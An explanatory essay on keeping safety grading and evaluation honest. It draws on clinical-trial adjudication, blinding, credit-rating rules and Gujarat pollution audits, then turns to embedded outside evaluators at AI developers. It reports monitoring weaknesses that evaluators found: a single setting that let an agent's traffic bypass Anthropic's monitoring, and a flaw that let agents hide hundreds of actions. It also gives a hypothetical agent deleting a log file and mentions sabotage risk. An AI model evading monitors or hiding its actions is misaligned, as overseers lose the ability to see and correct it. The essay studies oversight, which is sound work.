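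Medical researchers face the same choice. In many drug trials, hospital doctors report which patients have had a stroke or heart attack, and a central committee then re-assesses the reports. A committee that sees only reported events can reject false reports but cannot find events that doctors missed. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (2017) lists four open questions about such committees, including whether they should re-assess every outcome or only suspected events.

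### Where a second look changed little

These committees also provide the best evidence that expert re-assessment can waste money. Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, collected trials in which both hospital assessors and a central committee had judged outcomes that required some interpretation. They calculated how well each treatment worked using the hospital's judgements, then using the committee's.

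*Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reports that the ratio between the two estimates averaged 1.00 across the 47 trials, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.97 to 1.04. On average, then, the committees made no difference. Godolphin and colleagues found a similar ratio, 1.02, in 14 stroke trials. They estimated that each corrected outcome cost about £2,300 on average in nine trials.

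Assessors in many of these trials did not know which treatment a patient had received, so they could not favour one, and a blind committee had little bias to remove. Many of the outcomes were also fairly clear. Hospitals and committees agreed about 90% of the time on whether a patient had suffered a stroke, but in one trial they agreed only 54% of the time on how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious medical problem.

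The committees also did not need to be right about every patient, because a trial compares two groups. Suppose 20% of treated patients and 25% of untreated patients appear to have had strokes, and the committee rejects a tenth of the strokes in each group. The rates fall to 18% and 22.5%, but the rate among treated patients is still 20% lower. In three large stroke trials that Godolphin and colleagues describe, the committees reduced the number of events by similar amounts in both groups, and the estimated benefit hardly changed.

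A safety test with a fixed pass mark lacks this protection. The comparison with trials works better when a developer asks only whether its new model is safer than its last one. Graders who are equally lenient to both models usually still rank them correctly, unless they know which one is about to launch.

The average of 1.00 may also hide differences between kinds of trial. Ndounga Diakou and colleagues found that the committee's effect varied with whether the hospital's assessors knew the treatment and with how cases reached the committee, a pattern that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. They suggest that committees matter most when the first assessors are not blinded and the risk of misjudgement is high. Godolphin and colleagues cite weaker evidence for the effect of blinding alone, and stress that nobody has found a stroke trial in which this kind of bias changed the conclusions.

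In simulations, misjudging between about 2% and 6% of patients was enough to change a trial's result when the errors favoured one treatment. Random errors had to be far more common. In one simulated trial of 5,000 patients, about 65% of the strokes had to be misjudged to change the result. In AI grading too, it takes fewer errors to change a result when graders share a bias than when they err individually. The simulations therefore suggest spending a re-grading budget on grades from graders who knew the leadership priority, instead of spreading it evenly over all grades.

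### The look-back rule for credit ratings

Most of this evidence concerns whether re-grading works, but US financial law also specifies when someone must do it and what happens in the meantime. If a credit rating analyst leaves to work for a company, underwriter or sponsor whose debt the analyst helped to rate in the previous year, the agency must review the rating. *Conflicts of Interest and Credit Rating Agencies* explains that the review is meant to determine whether the conflict of interest influenced the rating, and to revise it if so.

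If the review finds that a conflict influenced a rating, Rule 17g-8 requires the agency to promptly decide whether the current rating must change so that it results solely from the agency's documented methods (Code of Federal Regulations, *Policies, procedures, and internal controls*, 2020). The agency must then publish either a revised rating or an affirmation of the old one.

If the agency has done neither within 15 calendar days of discovering the influence, it must publicly place the rating on watch or under review and give the conflict as the reason. Investors therefore learn that the rating is in doubt while the agency is still deciding what to do.

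An AI developer could copy this almost directly. If a safety grader is found to have applied for a job on the launch team, the developer would have 15 days to re-grade the responses. After that, it would have to tell users and outside evaluators that the model's safety result was under review. The deadline keeps an awkward review from dragging on until the model is replaced. Fifteen days may be too long for a model already in use, but a developer could meet a shorter deadline, because re-grading a few hundred responses is much faster than re-rating a complicated bond.

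The trigger, a change of employer, is also worth copying because anyone can check it, so the review does not depend on a colleague's willingness to make an accusation. But it misses analysts who hoped for a new job and did not get it, and those who wanted a promotion within the agency. Both may have inflated ratings just as much.

The rule is weaker on who does the re-grading, because the agency reviews its own rating. The look-back paragraph does not require the reviewer to be an outsider or to work without seeing the first rating. An analyst's former colleagues could find the old rating reasonable and affirm it. The Mayfield case and the exam studies suggest that they often would, even in good faith.

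The public deadline also starts running only when the agency decides that a conflict influenced the rating, so it never starts if the agency reviews a suspicious rating and finds no influence. Starting it at the departure, or in AI grading when the job application is discovered, would close this gap but cause some false alarms.

### What re-grading cannot reach

All these methods start from an existing grade and a record of the item. Pressure that acts earlier may leave nothing to re-grade. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so even perfect re-grading of its existing test results would not have produced a sycophancy score. A team that expects a bad result can drop a test, shorten it, or choose easier prompts, and every remaining grade may still be correct. An investigator can discover this only by comparing the tests the team ran with a list written before the pressure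 began.

Re-grading also leaves in place a standard that was set under pressure. When England published its first results from reformed A-levels, the main school-leaving exams, in 2002, critics alleged that officials had manipulated the grade boundaries to keep results in line with earlier years. Brooks recounts that thousands of scripts were then marked again. Accurate new marks cannot correct a boundary in the wrong place. If a developer's leadership has raised the permitted failure rate from 2% to 3%, someone has to review that decision separately.

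Re-graders also see only what somebody saved. In the REVASCAT stroke trial, local staff assessed patients' disability, and central experts judged the same patients again from recordings. Godolphin and colleagues report that the two agreed on 63% of patients when the experts had phone recordings and 87% when they had video. Much of the disagreement over the phone recordings probably came from what the experts could not see, but an investigator who looked only at the phone figure might have suspected the local staff of bias.

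If a safety grader watched an AI agent work for an hour but saved only its final answer, a re-grader would miss a failed attempt to delete a log file and pass the agent for lack of evidence. If the developer has since replaced the model, nobody can run the test again. Credit rating has an equivalent problem, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires rating agencies to consider controls that make analysts document their steps in enough detail for a later reviewer to check them.

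Correcting ratings does not change a model that has already been trained on them. In the earlier example, training on ratings with a three-point shift multiplied the odds of the favoured kind of answer by about 3.3, and those odds would stay the same after re-grading. To remove the bias, the developer would have to train a new reward model on the corrected ratings, then retrain the chatbot from a copy saved before the biased ratings affected it.

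Re-grading a random sample could help the developer decide whether re-grading every comparison is worth the expense. InstructGPT's raters disagreed on about 27% of comparisons. At that rate, blind outsiders would need to re-grade about 2,400 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of three percentage points. The developer could then estimate the average bias, but the ratings outside the sample would remain uncorrected.

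The developer would also have to trace what else the ratings affected. It may have trained an AI judge on them, or trained a later model on the chatbot's answers. The judge and the later model could both retain the bias even after the developer had corrected every original rating, and the judge might then give the retrained chatbot a poor score because its answers no longer show the bias.

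## Blinding, separate pay and outside evaluators

Preventing a biased grade is easier than tracing everything it has affected. The simplest precaution is blinding, which means withholding information that could bias the graders. If a developer cannot hide what leadership wants from its graders, it can still change what the graders stand to gain from a grade, or bring in evaluators who work for someone else.

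### Blinding in medical trials

The best evidence on blinding comes from medicine. In a drug trial, the person judging how each patient is doing may know who received the new treatment and hope that it works.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials in which one set of assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and another did not, and compared how well the treatment seemed to work according to each set. For yes-or-no outcomes that call for judgement, the ratio between the two results was 0.64, as the later review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports. A ratio of 1 would mean that blinding made no difference.

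Suppose half of the untreated patients get worse, and blinded assessors find that 44% of the treated patients do. At a ratio of 0.64, assessors who knew the treatments would report about 34% instead, making a 6-point benefit look like a 16-point one. The ratio is imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 0.43 to 0.96. In 2013 Hróbjartsson and colleagues made the same comparison for outcomes scored on a scale and found that assessors who knew the treatments exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations, with a range of 0.06 to 0.40.

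The MetaBLIND study (Moustgaard and colleagues, 2020) found almost no difference between trials that blinded their assessors and trials that did not. It covered 1,153 trials, sorted into groups that had tested similar treatments. For outcomes that call for an observer's judgement, the average ratio between the two kinds of trial was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* used a similar design on side effects in 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00. This result is less relevant here, because an assessor who hopes a drug works may not be thinking about its side effects.

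Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded judgements of the same patients, so little except blinding could explain a consistent gap. MetaBLIND compared different trials, which also differed in size, how ill the patients were, and how carefully the researchers worked. Any of these differences could hide an effect of blinding or look like one. Published reports are also often vague about who was blinded, and each misclassified trial pulls the ratio towards 1.

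But few trials have two sets of assessors, and those that do are probably unusual, because researchers are most likely to pay for a second set when they suspect that the first will be biased. The figure of 0.64 may therefore exaggerate the bias in an ordinary trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of comparisons both within and between trials, concluded that unblinded assessors overestimate benefits. It rated the certainty of this conclusion as moderate from the comparisons within trials and low from those between trials.

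Both results could be correct. Knowing the treatment may affect assessments considerably when the outcome is ambiguous and the assessor cares about it, but hardly at all in the many trials where either condition is missing. Both conditions hold for a safety grader judging a partial refusal in launch week. In the earlier example of a launch that depends on six borderline responses, a bias of 0.23 standard deviations would cut the chance of a delay from 66% to about 47%. If assessors in the trials had split their bias between marking up treated patients and marking down untreated ones, the chance would fall only to about 57%.

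### What a developer can hide from its graders

A developer can withhold at least four facts from someone who grades single responses, though each of them can leak.

| Fact | How to hide it | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Which company's model wrote the response | Remove names and logos | A recognisable style, or a response in which the model names itself |
| Which version wrote it | Mix old and new responses in one queue | New abilities, or references to recent events |
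| The launch date | Leave it out of briefings and keep the workload steady | News reports, or a sudden rush of work |
| What the grade will be used for | Put training items and release tests in the same queue | Prompts that graders recognise from earlier safety tests |

Style is the hardest of these to remove. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right about 97% of the time. It still worked well after another AI model had rewritten or translated the texts. Human raters have no such training, but someone who grades hundreds of responses a week will probably learn to recognise a client's model by the phrases it often uses and the way it formats lists. Rewriting every response in a neutral style would hide some of these habits, but it might also remove what the rater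 is supposed to grade.

A developer can check whether blinding has worked by asking graders, after a batch, which of two models wrote each response. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding may have failed. But graders who assume that the newer model is better will attribute the better answers to it, and they will often be right even if the blinding has worked.

A developer controls everything in an AI judge's prompt, so it can easily hide a launch date. It cannot always hide whose work the judge is grading. Anthropic had one of its Claude models review part of the company's own risk assessment of Claude models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The review opened by disclosing this conflict of interest and called the assessment candid, but it also made three criticisms. One was that Anthropic had fully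 redacted an incident that was especially informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A grader that isn't blind can evidently still find fault, but nobody can tell whether this review was lenient overall without a comparable one by a judge unconnected to Anthropic.

Blinding works less well for assessing a whole model or the company's safeguards around it, because the context that could bias assessors is often context they need to judge well. When METR tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, it found weaknesses that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. For work like this, a developer or regulator has to give assessors a great deal of information and change their incentives instead of blinding them.

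### The Gujarat pollution audits

The most informative experiment on assessors' incentives took place in Gujarat, India, where many factories must pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and could switch the next year. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories over two years, while the rest kept the old system.

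In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so no plant could reward or punish its auditor. Soon after the audits, other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their emissions. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Auditors therefore passed nearly nine in ten of the plants that broke the limit. Their readings clustered just below the limit, much as exam scores in New York clustered just above the pass mark. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the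 improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. The regulator punished extreme violations most severely, so these plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. Accurate audits would probably have achieved much less if nobody had been ready to act on them.

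The researchers introduced these changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results. Random assignment stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor. The fixed fee removed the threat of losing a client, and it was high enough to pay for real measurements, which cut-price auditors may have skipped under the old system. Repeat measurements made it likely that someone would catch a false reading, and that risk might have been enough even if plants had continued to choose and pay their auditors. Bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year, when auditors also had more experience of the new system. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed several groups of plants, each with a different combination of reforms.

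An AI developer that copied only the central pool might therefore get most of the benefit or almost none. The repeat measurements would also be harder to copy, because two honest safety graders can disagree about a half-refusal, whereas a second technician can test the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Paying graders for agreement would then reward guesswork, as expert checks on raters' labels can.

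A pollution regulator can enter a factory, but outsiders can examine an unreleased AI model only if its developer allows it. For AI, it therefore matters who grants access and who controls publication, as well as who selects and pays the assessor.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Most outside evaluators have tested AI models remotely, shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents and found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely.

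METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. CNA reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says the findings helped strengthen its production safeguards and that it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected them. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

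This pilot was separate from METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In September, after both, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of September, in which six companies accepted independent assessment of their safety controls.

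| | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Two researchers, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with escorts | A broad summary; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; METR can publicly question redactions |
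| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six staff, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved staff | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The other three OpenAI agreements are narrower than Apollo's or less precisely defined. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, work that OpenAI says is mainly for its own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi quotes the agreements at length, welcomes all four as a start but thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an assessment.

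### Who selects and pays

In all of these cases the developer chose its evaluators, as Gujarat's factories used to choose their auditors. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve individual members of the evaluators' teams. A developer has a legitimate reason to vet people who will see its secrets. But if it can also reject someone for being too critical elsewhere, every evaluator has a reason to avoid that reputation. The developer then appears to influence the evaluators even when they are all honest.

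Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, directly for evaluations, although it says that "funding should come from pooled or government sources" in the long term. METR uses its own money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* also describes a letter that more than 100 AI researchers signed on the day of the Accenture announcement. They wrote that embedded evaluators should not belong to AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept any payment that depends on their findings.

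Accenture's position is hard to reconcile with the letter, because it also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's tools to other firms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. The letter's ban on payments that depend on findings also leaves a gap, because an auditor can know without a written agreement that a failing report could lose them next year's work, as auditors in Gujarat did.

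Refusing the developer's money does not remove the problem either. METR says in its disclosures that it takes no payment from AI companies, but that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship" with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and it rents space in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

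Access to the most advanced models can influence a non-profit that exists to study them, much as a fee influences a consulting firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes present-day evaluators as dependent on company goodwill. Its goal is a system in which their access and finances are secure whatever they find. Paying evaluators from a central pool would secure only their finances, since a developer could still withhold its next model from a critic.

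Evaluators can sometimes criticise a developer without losing access, which is somewhat reassuring. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access that any evaluator has publicly described. Apollo also declined in February to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. But these are only the cases that became public, and we would not know if an evaluator had softened a complaint to keep its access.

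A rule against all personal ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed safety in the nuclear industry, told NPR that experts' careers will usually have crossed those of the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing conflicts, rotating evaluators, and making them wait before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. Nuclear and banking supervisors already have rules of this kind. A drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

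### Who grants access and time

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard that lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard calls for evaluators to have at least the freedom to ask the model any question, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

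Evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard for their own profession, and its lead author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors. The standard is not binding, but it makes shortfalls visible. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it agreed to give the non-profit SecureBio five business days to test the model's knowledge of biology, but SecureBio received four. SecureBio recorded in its AEF-1 disclosure that at least 20 are often necessary under the standard, and that it had reduced the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice before a release is common.

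Apollo's four months at OpenAI are a large improvement on four days. Critics object mainly to the limits on what the November assessors can see and whom they can meet. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back.

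OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

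Some of this is fair, since the field is only months old and even Charnock and colleagues, who want much broader access, accept that internal messages mix safety matters with personal information and unrelated trade secrets. But the claim that there are no standards goes too far, because the AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for embedded assessments. The pre-approved list is the most troubling restriction. Assessors need to meet employees who doubt a safety grade, and few of them will come forward if OpenAI is told of the conversation first, particularly after the October dismissals.

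METR's access at Anthropic comes closer to the September promises. Its staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors, though they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant any further request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and explain each refusal to the evaluator.

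Even generous access can leave an evaluator dependent. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the infrastructure it runs on (computing power, data, funding and access to models). They studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that authority over design alone brought at most partial independence. The projects are very different from METR's work, but the distinction applies. OpenAI's agreement lets METR set its own priorities and choose its own experiments within a training run that OpenAI has selected. If the worst behaviour occurred in another run, METR could miss it however well it chose its experiments.

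### Who controls publication

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. A developer with this power can mislead the public without changing a word, by blocking unfavourable reports. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and four are unfavourable. If developers block three of those four, the public sees one unfavourable report out of seven, or 14% instead of 40%, even though every published sentence is true. A developer that re-grades only the failures distorts the results in the same way.

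A narrower right to redact is much less harmful, especially if readers know when the developer has used it. METR stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the text noted it. Readers of the summer pilot's public summary have no such assurance, because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had taken out. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

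Apollo's terms are better than the pilot's. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish anything it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is a useful safeguard because readers then know that something is missing, though not what it is. Transluce has less freedom, since Mowshowitz reports that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

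Anthropic has agreed not to veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly challenge them without revealing what they contain. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

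METR's terms are also not typical of Anthropic's arrangements. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Secrecy is most justified on this subject, because a detailed finding could help someone build a weapon. But redaction would deal with that danger, whereas a right of approval also lets Anthropic block findings that are merely embarrassing.

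A developer can keep material from the public and still have it scrutinized if a trusted outsider reads everything and reports on what the public cannot see. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic gave it the unredacted version, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria. Charnock and colleagues want a similar statement in every embedded assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They also want serious concerns to go to the developer's board if management does not deal with them. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because a regulator read the reports, but with most AI developers, no one except the developer has to read an evaluator's findings, and the developer can usually decide what to do about them.

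### State laws

An Illinois law, SB 315, will make some outside scrutiny compulsory. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028 they must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with these requirements.

But a compliance audit does not grade the model. A developer could meet every requirement even if its framework tolerated a great deal of risk. Charnock and colleagues also quote wording that says the developer "retains" the auditor, which suggests that it will choose and pay the firm. Gujarat's audits, which were also compulsory, worked that way before the reform.

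As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. State approval could exclude incompetent certifiers and those with obvious conflicts of interest. But because the legal protection would make a certificate valuable, a developer free to choose among several approved organisations would have a strong reason to pick the most lenient.

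As the Gujarat reforms suggest, either state could try assigning auditors at random from an approved list, paying them from fees that all developers contribute, and having a second organisation repeat part of their work. The list for any one audit would be short, because there are only a few dozen evaluators in the world and some are expert in a single kind of risk. The state would also have to guarantee access, because a developer could still limit a financially independent auditor to four days and a fixed list of people to meet.
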